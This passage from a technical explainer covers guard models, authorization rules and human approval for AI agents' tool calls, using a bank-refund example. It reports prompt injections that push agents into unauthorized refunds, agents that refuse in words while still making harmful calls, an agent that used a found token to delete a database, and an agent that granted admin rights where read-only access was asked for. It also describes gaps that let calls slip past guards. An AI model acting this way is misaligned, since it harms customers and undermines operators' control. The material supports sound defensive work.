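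Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models by measuring a pattern of activity that separates harmful from harmless requests in chat. The pattern was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present. Restoring it to its chat level reversed only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma. In most of these reversals, the model made no call rather than a safer one. The weakened pattern therefore explains at most part of the gap.

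The study is limited to five fairly small open models, and the researchers inspected a single attempted call without running it. The prompts with tools also named those tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) helps separate the two, because showing tool descriptions to the eight models it tested substantially reduced refusals in all of them, even without any instruction to use a tool.

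Gupta and colleagues' scoring code flags a call if the required approval ticket is missing or reads "skip_approval". A made-up ticket number would pass, because the code checks only the text of the call, not whether the ticket exists.

Newer models can do much better. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models plainly unethical workplace requests in five languages. A judge model found a harmful call alongside a refusal or objection in 8.6% of the 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive tool call. The exact rate is uncertain because a human check confirmed only two-thirds of these labels. But GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 each made no substantive calls in 6,480 cases. Gemini also completed all 110 legitimate tasks in a separate check, so it was not simply avoiding tools. The requests were blunter than the jailbreaks in *Mind the GAP*, which probably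 made them easier to refuse.

*Mind the GAP* and *Behavior Beyond Text* measure models' refusals, not commercial guardrails, so neither the 219 cases nor the 66% gives a filter's miss rate. A filter on the incoming request might have stopped many of these runs before the model acted. But the final answer contained a refusal in all 219 cases, so a filter that checked only that answer would have had nothing to block.

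## Guard models that judge tool calls

A filter that reads only a £25 refund call cannot determine whether the customer asked for the refund. A guard model for tool calls also receives the conversation and the earlier tool results, and it judges the call before the bank's software runs it.

Suppose a customer asks the bank's agent to list his October payments. One payment reference contains a hidden order to refund £500 to another account. The agent reads it in the lookup result and proposes the refund. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, introduce TS-Guard, a guard model for such cases. Its input would have four parts:

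| Input | In this example |
|---|---|
| The user's request | "List my October payments." |
| The history | The lookup call and its result, including the payment reference |
| The proposed call | A refund of £500, with the agent's written reasoning |
| The tool descriptions | What the lookup, refund and email tools do |

TS-Guard outputs a short analysis, then a yes-or-no answer on whether the user's request is malicious, another on whether an outside attack has diverted the agent, and finally a rating for the call. A rating of 0 means no risk, and 1 means serious harm. A rating of 0.5 is for disputed cases and for calls that are harmless in themselves but help with a malicious request. In the example, the answers should be no and yes, and the rating should be 1.

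The customer asked only for a list, so the request and the history together show that the refund was someone else's idea. But the guard cannot recognise a harmful call if the facts that make it harmful are not in any of the four inputs.

### TS-Guard's training and results

Mou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, on 2,193 steps from recorded agent runs. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers to each example and training favours the ones that score best. Each answer contained three verdicts and lost a third of its score for each wrong one. Training on all three verdicts worked better than training on the rating alone, and produced fewer false alarms.

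The researchers tested the guard on TS-Bench, a set of 7,188 other steps from three sources. One source is AgentHarm, a benchmark that includes harmful tasks, such as faking a video of two politicians and posting it as real. For that task, making the video gets a 0.5 and posting it gets a 1. Another source is AgentDojo, where the user's task is harmless and the danger comes from injected instructions. Calls that serve the attacker get a 1 if they change something, and the researchers left out those that change nothing. The test therefore gives little evidence of how the guard handles an agent that looks up private data on an attacker's orders.

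In the table, ratings of 0.5 and above count as unsafe. The false positive rates are calculated from the accuracy and recall that Mou and colleagues report.

| Guard | AgentHarm: unsafe calls caught | AgentHarm: safe calls flagged | AgentDojo: unsafe calls caught | AgentDojo: safe calls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 97% | 46% | 89% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 78% | 100% | 62% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81% | 18% | 22% | 4% |
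| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 85% | 31% | 2% | 1% |

The text guard models Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard catch most of the calls in AgentHarm because the user's request is openly harmful, but they miss most of those in AgentDojo, where an attacker's payment looks much like any other. GPT-4o, by contrast, tends to flag the next call once an injected instruction appears in the history, even if the agent has ignored the instruction.

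TS-Guard performs far better than the other three on AgentDojo, but on AgentHarm it flags nearly half of the safe tool calls, too many for a bank to accept in a live service.

The middle rating is also unreliable. If the operator lets calls rated 0.5 through, TS-Guard's recall on AgentDojo falls from 89% to 53%. No calls in that part of the test are labelled 0.5, so the guard must have given the middle rating to more than a third of the calls that should have been rated 1. A bank that blocked only calls rated 1 would lose much of the protection.

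### Single steps and whole runs

TS-Guard is a step-level guard, meaning it judges one call before that call runs. A trajectory-level guard judges a whole run, usually after it has ended. It cannot stop the £500 refund, but it can help the bank find runs to investigate. It can also use later evidence, such as where the agent sent a file that it had a good reason to open.

The correct label for a whole run can differ from the correct labels for its steps. If an agent makes three harmless lookups and one bad refund, the run is unsafe but three of its four steps are safe. A guard that reacts to any sign of trouble will do well at judging runs but badly at judging individual steps.

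Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *StepGuard*. They compared AgentDoG, an existing guard that specialises in whole trajectories, with Qwen3-4B, the general model it is built on, and with their own guard, StepGuard, published in August 2026. The table gives average accuracy over three trajectory benchmarks and two parts of TS-Bench.

| Model | Accuracy on trajectories | Accuracy on steps |
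|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.5% | 79.3% |
| AgentDoG, built on Qwen3-4B | 74.1% | 52.5% |
| TS-Guard | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| StepGuard | 83.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 81.3% |

AgentDoG's additional training raised its score by less than 4 points on trajectories and lowered it by almost 27 on steps. The trained model flagged far too many safe actions. In a closer analysis, it caught 98.8% of unsafe actions but passed only 26.5% of safe ones. An operator who chose a guard for live blocking by its trajectory score could therefore end up with one that performs worse than the same model without the additional training.

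StepGuard does well on both tasks with only 4 billion parameters, but its lead over TS-Guard on steps is tiny and comes entirely from AgentDojo. TS-Guard was slightly more accurate on AgentHarm.

Zheng and colleagues trained StepGuard on artificial runs that differ at one decision. They generated a run in which the agent does something unsafe, then kept everything before that step and generated two other endings. In one, the agent refuses, and in the other, it avoids the danger and finishes the task. They also generated harmless runs with the same tools. The guard therefore could not succeed by treating a suspicious history or a powerful tool as proof of harm.

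StepGuard still makes these mistakes, but less often. The researchers examined all 575 of its errors in the tests. Of the 307 false alarms, 134 were legitimate uses of sensitive tools, and another 79 were cases where the agent had safely handled something suspicious. A bank whose agent issues refunds all day would worry more about false alarms on legitimate tool use. The 268 misses had no single main cause. Some involved malicious intent that StepGuard overlooked, and others involved limits on authority or harm that built up over several steps.

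Zheng and colleagues also put StepGuard in front of a working agent. On AgentDojo, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the agent completed about as many harmless tasks as before. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer and less predictable tasks, attack success fell from 21.2% to 9.3%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 73.3% to 66.7%. Task completion fell most on AgentHarm, where the share of harmless tasks completed dropped from 70.9% to 52.8%.

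Each check took about 0.6 seconds. An AgentDojo task needed about four checks on average, which took 2.5 seconds, or 7% of the task's total time. For an agent that made 40 calls, the checks would add 24 seconds.

### The same action in another format

Most of these tests present a tool call as JSON, a standard format that lists each argument by name. Many coding agents instead have one general tool that runs whatever code or command they write. The bank's refund could take any of these forms:

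| Format | The refund |
|---|---|
| JSON | Tool: refund. Arguments: {"amount": 25, "reason": "duplicate fee"} |
| Python | refund(amount=25, reason="duplicate fee") |
| Shell command | refund --amount 25 --reason "duplicate fee" |

All three versions would do the same thing, so a guard should give them the same verdict. In October 2026, *TOOLROSETTA* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger) tested this by rewriting 1,938 steps from the AgentDojo and AgentHarm parts of TS-Bench. A program wrote the Python and shell versions, then converted each one back to confirm that the tool and arguments were unchanged. The table shows false positive rates on AgentDojo for the five specialised guards.

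| Guard | JSON | Shell command |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 8% | 29% |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | 67% |
| AgentDoG | 63% | 93% |
| Safiron | 16% | 63% |
| StepGuard | 4% | 4% |

In the new format, four of the five guards wrongly blocked more safe calls, and their false positive rates rose by 21 to 47 percentage points. TS-Guard blocked 196 of 868 safe calls that it had previously allowed. It also caught a few more unsafe calls, but not enough to compensate, so the new format had made it stricter and also worse at telling safe calls from unsafe ones. Large general models hardly changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts didn't change on any AgentDojo step, and Claude Sonnet 5's false positive rate rose by 2.5 points.

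TS-Guard's training on JSON calls may partly explain its errors on shell commands. The shell syntax seems to matter too, because the Python version raised TS-Guard's false positive rate by only about 5 points. But StepGuard was also trained on JSON and was almost unaffected. Its training on different actions in the same context may have taught it to judge a call by what it does, though Demirkiran and Ernstberger say that with only five guards they cannot tell which property protects StepGuard. The figures for ShieldAgent, AgentDoG and Safiron need some caution, because their developers designed them for plans or whole trajectories and they did poorly here even on JSON.

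The remedy for these examples is a parser, a short program that extracts the tool's name and arguments from the command and passes them to the guard as JSON. The guard then receives exactly its original input, so the effect disappears. This works because the researchers' program wrote every command in a form that it could reverse. A real agent might write a script that loops through a list of customers and refunds each one, which no simple parser could turn into a single call.

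The agent's written reasoning also affects the guard's verdicts. When the researchers removed it, Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly blocked fewer AgentDojo calls, apparently because the reasoning had repeated the attacker's words. But AgentDoG's rate of wrongly blocked calls rose by 12 points. A bank that changes its agent's model should therefore test the guard again, because the agent's written reasoning will change too.

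Another remedy is to train a guard on several formats from the start. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) presented 1,000 safety cases in up to five formats each, including a user's prompt, a conversation and a record of an agent's run. Training pushed the model's internal representations of the different versions of each case closer together. It also penalised the model for being more confident about one version than its results on the others justified.

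The resulting guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored an average of 45 F1 points higher than the model it started from across three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats. Its calibration error fell by 35 points, and it performed about as well as before on ordinary prompts and responses. Much of the gain is due to a poor starting point, since the original model was a text guard that missed most violations in agent runs. Pham and colleagues did not test the same call in both JSON and shell form, so it is uncertain whether their guard would avoid the problem that Demirkiran and Ernstberger found.

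### Checking the text against checking the action

All this effort assumes that checking an agent's actions prevents more harm than checking its words. Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, tested the assumption directly. They gave four models 400 scenarios involving payments, health records, email, files and databases, and system administration. Three annotators had agreed on which scenarios were unsafe. Each model went through every scenario under four conditions, which makes 6,400 runs:

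- With no guardrail, the software ran whatever the model called.
- With text-only checks, a guard read the model's text and decided whether the tool could run.
- With checks before the action, the guard read the proposed call, its arguments, the user's prompt and the model's reasoning.
- With checks and a revised plan, the model also received the guard's objection and could try again.

The table shows how often an unsafe call ran.

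| Condition | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 8.0% | 16.8% | 8.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Text-only checks | 7.2% | 14.0% | 2.4% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| Checks before the action | 5.2% | 13.2% | 6.8% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| Checks and a revised plan | 4.4% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 7.1% |

Verma and colleagues found that checks before the action, on their own, cut unsafe calls by 27%, and text-only checks cut them by 24%. Their headline result attributes a 33% cut to the checks, but that figure comes from the last condition, which adds the revised plan.

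Compared with no guardrail, the checks before the action made a statistically significant difference (p = 0.027), and the text-only checks fell just short of significance (p = 0.060). The difference between the two kinds of check was not significant (p = 0.744). A gap at least this large would appear about three times in four even if they worked equally well. Adding a revised plan had no significant benefit either (p = 0.614).

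Each model appears to have faced 250 unsafe scenarios, since that number makes every percentage in the model columns a whole number of runs and also fits the p-values. If so, unsafe calls ran in 81 of 1,000 runs with text-only checks and in 77 of 1,000 with checks before the action.

The average also combines opposite results from different models. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini, checking the action worked better, as one would expect. For Claude, checking the text worked much better. Verma and colleagues attribute this to Claude's tendency not to call the tool when it refuses in words. But a run without a call was already safe with no guardrail, so this cannot explain the fall from 8.0% to 2.4%. Perhaps Claude more often mentioned the danger in its text while making a risky call, so the text check could detect it. Without Claude, the averages are 10.0% for text and 8.0% for actions, but excluding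 a model after seeing its results is a poor way to decide which check works better.

A larger problem is that the guard was weak, so the experiment is better evidence about this product than about where to put a check. The guard let through nearly three-quarters of the unsafe calls that would have run without it. In system administration, the unsafe rate fell only from 21.5% to 16.5%, even with revised plans. A better guard might well have shown a clear advantage for checking actions. TS-Guard caught 89% of unsafe calls on AgentDojo, although the two tests are not comparable.

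The guard wrongly flagged only about 2% of cases in every condition. Verma and colleagues also report that task completion stayed level, but they put it at about 71% in the text and 34% to 38% in a figure caption. They work for Responsible AI Labs, which publishes RAIL Guard, and they acknowledge that its model-based scores may be biased and still need to be compared with human judgment.

Only one of 1,600 runs without a guardrail combined a refusal with a tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira, who tested the previous year's models, counted 219 such runs under their safety prompt alone. The difference may be due to newer models, more explicit scenarios or a stricter definition.

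### Stopping the run or sending the call back

When a guard rejects a call, the software can end the run or return the objection to the agent. In the October payments example, ending the run stops the £500 refund but leaves an innocent customer without his list. If the agent instead receives feedback such as "this refund comes from a payment reference and the user did not ask for it", it can drop the refund and finish the task.

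Mou and colleagues compared the two responses, using TS-Guard for both. These are the results with GPT-4o as the agent:

| Response | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: user tasks completed | AgentHarm: harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% | 23.5 |
| End the run | 1.0% | 20.8% | 4.3 |
| Send feedback | 1.2% | 42.8% | 6.0 |

On AgentDojo, giving feedback instead of ending the run doubled the number of completed tasks and barely reduced safety. On AgentHarm, where the user's own request is harmful and there is no legitimate task to complete, ending the run was slightly safer. The comparison is imperfect because the version that ended the run also had a separate filter for prompt attacks, which may have stopped some harmless tasks.

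Feedback works better when it tells the agent what was wrong. With a smaller agent model, feedback that included TS-Guard's full analysis reduced the attack success rate on another benchmark from 86.5% to 7.0%, while the rating alone reduced it to 26.0%.

In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a guard that returns "proceed", "update" or "refuse". They trained it to answer "update" when an injected instruction has contaminated a legitimate task, and "refuse" when the whole task is harmful. After an "update", the agent revises its plan and the guard checks it again. If no revision passes within a fixed number of attempts, the call never runs.

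Across four agent models and two kinds of prompt injection, Sun and colleagues' system reduced the average attack success rate from 74.5% to 10.4% and raised task success from 28.5% to 68.6%. They also ran Mou and colleagues' older system on three of the agents. When the injection came through a tool result, those agents completed only 10% to 16% of user tasks, compared with 62% to 81% under the new system. Mou and colleagues had reported 49% and 58% on the same benchmark with other agents. Each team's method did best in its own tests, so the bank would have to try both with its own agent. With Kimi 2.5 as the agent, the new system blocked fewer of the tool-result injections than the older one, and 7.7% succeeded compared with 2.9%.

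Feedback from a guard might lead an agent to keep rewording a bad call until it passes. Verma and colleagues saw no agent switch to a different unsafe call after an objection, but they examined only 31 revisions, so the true rate could still be as high as about one in ten. StepGuard is more cautious and tells the agent to reconsider without showing it the guard's reasons.

Feedback can also correct ordinary mistakes. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service, email and finance. About a third contained a complication, such as a tool error or an injected instruction. Three checks ran in parallel before each tool call. For the bank's refund, they might test whether the call includes an account number, whether the agent has skipped a necessary step such as looking up the charge, and whether the call is needed. If a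 check failed, the agent could revise the call up to twice. If the call still failed, the software blocked it and alerted a person.

The checks raised the success rates of all six models tested by 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points over no defence. Safety instructions in the system prompt changed the rates by −0.3 to +5.5 points. The checks helped every model more than the instructions did, but not always by much. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 7.7 points from the checks and 5.5 from the instructions, which take far less compute.

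Naik and colleagues looked more closely at one model, Claude Opus 4.5, on one agent toolkit. With the checks, it passed 30 of the 151 scenarios it had failed without them, or 19.9%. It failed 2 of the 429 it had previously passed, which the researchers call a false positive rate of 0.5%. The usual measure would be higher because it also counts good calls that a check wrongly rejected in scenarios where the agent still succeeded.

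Most of these failures were missing or repeated tool calls, so the gains are mainly in reliability. A refund without a lookup is also a safety problem, but a badly formatted date usually isn't. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also generated the scenarios, ran the checks and graded the results. People agreed with its grades in 56 of 60 sampled cases, which supports the grading, but the checks could still have done well partly because the same model, applying similar criteria, did both the checking and the grading.

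## Permissions, fixed rules and human approval

A filter or guard model classifies a call by estimating whether it looks harmful or forbidden. Authorization is a separate decision about whether the caller may take that action on that object at that moment.

A customer's polite request for a neighbour's balance may pass a content filter because it looks harmless, even though the customer has no right to see the balance. A permission check can miss an abusive email if the agent is allowed to send email.

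Classifiers and authorization rules also depend on different evidence. Rewording a message can change a classifier's result, but an authorization rule compares facts, such as the caller's role and the refund amount, and gives the same answer whenever those facts are the same. The wording of the conversation affects that answer only if it changes the call the agent makes.

Least privilege is the principle that an account should have only the permissions its work requires. The bank's agent has to look up the current customer, send emails and issue small refunds. It never has to delete records, so its account should not be able to. The restriction works even if the bank hasn't foreseen why the agent might try to delete them. PocketOS lacked this protection, since its token for managing web domains could also delete the database.

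Agents can give other people more access than they need. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to arrange read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and an automated check stopped it.

### A refund rule in Cedar

Amazon's policy engine for agents is AgentCore Policy, which became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). It works with a gateway, a server that sits between the agent and its tools. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* sets one up for refunds. For the bank, a call would go through these steps:

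1. The agent sends the gateway a tool's name and arguments. In a live service, a token that identifies the caller comes with them.
2. The policy engine compares the call with the bank's rules, which are in Cedar, an open-source language for authorization.
3. The engine refuses the call unless at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does.
4. The gateway passes an allowed call to the tool. The engine logs its decision either way.

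Suppose the bank's rule is "The customer-service agent may issue refunds of £100 or less." In Cedar, with invented names, it might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"BankTools___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"bank-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "service-agent" &&
  context.input.amount <= 100
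};
```

The first part identifies the kind of caller, the tool and the gateway, and the "when" part adds conditions. The role comes from the token, which the model cannot alter. The amount comes from the model's own tool call, so the rule has to limit it. If this were the bank's only rule, the engine would treat three calls from the agent as follows:

| Call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund £25 for a duplicate card fee | Allow | The role and amount both fit the rule |
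| Refund £500, as a hidden line in a payment reference ordered | Refuse | The amount is over £100 |
| Delete customer record 40718 | Refuse | No rule permits deletion |

The engine blocks the £500 refund without detecting the prompt injection, so rewording the hidden instruction would not help the attacker. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that when an agent requests its list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the rules would always block, so the model might never attempt the deletion.

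In this system the "resource" is the gateway, not the customer's account. To restrict lookups to the right customer, the bank would need another rule that compares the account number in the call with one in the token. It could first test its rules in AWS's log-only mode, which records each decision without enforcing it.

### Rules that depend on earlier calls

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so the rule above would not stop an agent that keeps retrying an unconfirmed £25 refund. AWS therefore released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can also use the history of a session.

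AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* uses a retail bank as its example. One rule limits the agent to three refund attempts on an account within an hour. Another requires a supervisor's approval for any refund above $500. The approval must be for the same charge and no more than 30 minutes old. A rule in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* allows transfers only to an account that an earlier lookup returned, which stops the agent from sending money to an account number it made up.

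Such rules are easy to get subtly wrong. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a $5,000 cap and three transfers of $2,000 that arrive together. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when the engine checks each one, so all three go through. Changing one word, so that the rule adds up requested transfers instead, makes the engine refuse the third.

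The history also covers only one session, and the calling software supplies the session's ID. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that starting a new session restarts the count. A bank that wants a firm daily limit on refunds should enforce it in the payment system as well.

### Formal rules in LEANGUARD

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, go further and prove mathematically that their engine applies its rules correctly. The system, published in November 2026, uses Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. It allows a call only when four conditions hold:

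allow = at least one permit applies, and every requirement is met, and no prohibition applies, and no check fails with an error

A requirement might be that the customer owns the order, that the agent has already read the order's status, or that the customer has confirmed this exact change. The facts come from the company's database and a record of earlier events, never from text in a tool result. In one of the researchers' examples, a tool result contains a hidden claim that the customer has approved a charge to a gift card. LEANGUARD blocks the call because there is no confirmation on record and the card isn't on the customer's account. A real confirmation applies to one exact call and can be used only once.

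The researchers tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 simulated customer-service tasks. Without a guard, at least one forbidden call took effect in 28 of 1,390 runs, or 2.0%. With LEANGUARD, the rate was 0.0%.

That zero was guaranteed, because the researchers counted violations by replaying each run through LEANGUARD's own rules, and LEANGUARD executes only calls that pass those rules. The result confirms that the software works as designed, but it could not have revealed a missing or mistaken rule. To look for those, the researchers had a language model compare the runs with the written policy. It flagged 9.7% of runs without a guard and 6.5% with LEANGUARD and feedback. Some of the remaining flags were the model's mistakes, and others concerned requirements that the formal rules left out.

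The table shows how often agents completed their tasks when each refusal came with the broken rule and a hint.

| Tasks | No guard | LEANGUARD with feedback | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 73.9% | 66.0% | −7.9 |
| Airline | 68.8% | 71.2% | +2.4 |
| Telecom | 73.3% | 75.8% | +2.5 |
| All | 72.7% | 70.9% | −1.8 |

The overall drop is not statistically significant (p = 0.21). When agents received only a bare refusal, success fell to 68.9%, a significant drop (p = 0.007). The airline gain is only six more successes in 250 runs. Part of the retail loss may come from a rule that allowed only one modification per order. This rule is stricter than the written policy and contributed to 158 refusals across the two guarded versions.

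Least privilege can stop an agent from completing harmless tasks if they need the permissions it removes. In a second test, the researchers let agents read the customer's own records and public data, but not change anything. Direct attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, largely because many of those tasks required changes. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely required changes, completion stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

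### Fixed patterns in Aegis

Fixed rules can also classify tool calls. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a firewall that extracts all the text from a tool call's arguments and compares it with 22 patterns, including ones for database attacks and leaked passwords. The firewall then checks the call against the operator's policies and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

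Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the researchers' own collection and wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were ordinary database queries containing an "or" condition, which resembles a known attack. An authorization rule based on the caller and the table would not have mistaken them for attacks. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds with everything on a local system, compared with 0.6 seconds for the guard model StepGuard. Aegis's patterns match known techniques, so its result on these 48 attacks is little evidence that it would block new ones.

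### Asking a person

Some tool calls are too important to leave to software and too varied for a fixed rule. OpenAI's toolkit can pause a run until the operator's program records a decision on such a call.

That program determines what the approver sees. OpenAI's sample code prints the tool's name, "cancel_order", but not the order number. It then approves every pending call in a loop, without asking anyone. The sample is only meant to show the mechanism, but if a developer copied it, no one would review the calls. Aegis shows its reviewers the tool's name, the full arguments and the risk signals. For a refund, the bank's staff would also need the customer's request, the charges on the account and any earlier refund.

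Most approval prompts in use display a raw command on one line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Even an expert can miss what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Weaknesses in users' review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports in that study. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do.

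People also approve by habit. In Claude Code, users accept 97% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence of habit because most commands are harmless, so Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a learned guard, blocked 89% of the same commands.

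Anthropic published the study to support making that reviewer the default, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. But interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) are consistent with the study's findings. Software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time.

People can also turn the prompts off. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered anything run through Python or a similar program, which in practice permits almost any action.

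*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) therefore treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget. The invented refund figures from earlier show how a fixed rule can conserve it. Of 1,000 refund calls, 960 concerned accounts with two settled fees, and only 2 of those were unauthorized. If the bank approves all 960 automatically, staff review only the other 40. Of those 40, 28 should be rejected, so a reviewer who approves by reflex will be wrong often enough for someone to notice.

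### Execute, ask or refuse

A guard model can also select which calls need human approval. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer "execute" for clearly safe actions, "refuse" for actions that are unacceptable whatever the user wants, and "ask" for actions whose acceptability depends on the user's intentions. The model reads the task, the earlier steps, the proposed action and, if available, a note of the user's preferences. The same action can therefore run immediately for one user and need confirmation for a more cautious one.

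The model assigns a probability to each verdict. If "refuse" is at least as likely as each of the others, the system refuses. Otherwise it calculates

q = P(execute) ÷ (P(execute) + P(ask))

and runs the action only if q reaches a threshold. Suppose the probabilities are 0.55 for execute, 0.35 for ask and 0.10 for refuse. Then q is 0.55 ÷ 0.90, or 0.61. At a threshold of 0.68 the system asks the user, and at 0.38 it goes ahead. Changing the threshold never turns a refusal into permission. In the researchers' tests, the best balance was at 0.78 for a password store and 0.38 for a customer-support ticketing system.

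| Guard | Correct verdicts | Asked when it should have executed | Executed when it should have asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry, familiar services | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, same services | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| Safety Sentry, unfamiliar email service | 85.4% | 16.5% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, same email service | 80.8% | 11.5% | 20.5% |

Safety Sentry had an advantage in the comparison on familiar services because it had learned the researchers' labelling scheme from 7,767 examples, while Claude received only a prompt. Its lead over Claude shrinks from 18 points on those services to less than 5 on the email service, where it also interrupts the user unnecessarily about one time in six. Each check took 1.57 seconds, so the bank would probably use Safety Sentry only for calls that no fixed rule can settle.

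### Can fixed rules solve the problem?

The argument for fixed rules is that the model can't override them. AWS argues that operators should treat the model as untrusted and enforce rules outside both the agent and its tools. For a limit such as £100 per refund, a fixed rule is clearly better than an instruction in the system prompt or a classifier's estimate. But the argument holds only if the rule is right, the call is checked against it and a permitted call is safe.

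People have to write the rules, and they make mistakes even in simple ones. In April 2026, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gave an example that limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the Cedar code beneath it required an amount under 500, so it would block a refund of exactly $500. Mistakes can also come from units. If the bank's refund tool counts in pence, the £100 rule above would cap refunds at £1.

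AWS's analysis software can catch some errors, such as a rule that requires a customer to be in both the Gold and Platinum tiers. It can't tell when a valid rule differs from what its author meant, and it doesn't work on rules with history conditions. Some policies, such as "act in the customer's best financial interest", can't be written as conditions on a tool call. Circumstances also change, as Michael and Roesner found in a review cited by *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), so a permission that was sensible in advance may not fit later.

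Rules also apply only to calls that reach the engine, just as a filter applies only at the intervention points where it runs. AgentCore's rules cover only traffic through its gateway, and Aegis misses any call made outside the software it monitors. A gateway in front of PocketOS's approved tools would probably not have received the deletion command, because the agent found a token in a file and contacted Railway directly. For a gateway to work, the operator has to keep other credentials out of the agent's reach and block other routes to the same systems.

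Finally, a permitted call can still cause harm. If the hidden order in the payment reference were for £90 instead of £500, the bank's rule would allow it. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described agents that did more than anyone had asked while staying within their permissions. Requiring the customer to confirm each refund on a separate screen would stop the £90 theft, provided the customer reads the screen.

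An agent can also do harm through what it writes. In Sankar and colleagues' attack tests, 289 attacks succeeded despite LEANGUARD, although it allowed no calls that changed anything in those attacks. The agents did the harm in their replies, for instance by misstating a bill or asking for passport details on a false pretext. Similarly, a permission to send email does not stop an agent from sending one that recommends shares.

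Authorization was never meant to judge content, so its inability to do so is not a fault in fixed rules, but it is a reason to use content filters as well. Some products now combine the two. Since June 2026, AgentCore policies have been able to include Bedrock's filters, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). One of AWS's examples allows a transfer only if the day's total stays below a cap, the accompanying text contains no account number, and the caller is not on a blocked list.

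The combined rule is only partly fixed. The total and the blocked list come from records, but a classifier detects the account numbers, and it sometimes misses them or flags other text by mistake. The engine can only allow or refuse a call, so if the agent drafts an email that includes an account number, the engine can block the email but cannot mask the number and send the rest. Unless the bank masked the number before the call reached the gateway, the customer would get no email.
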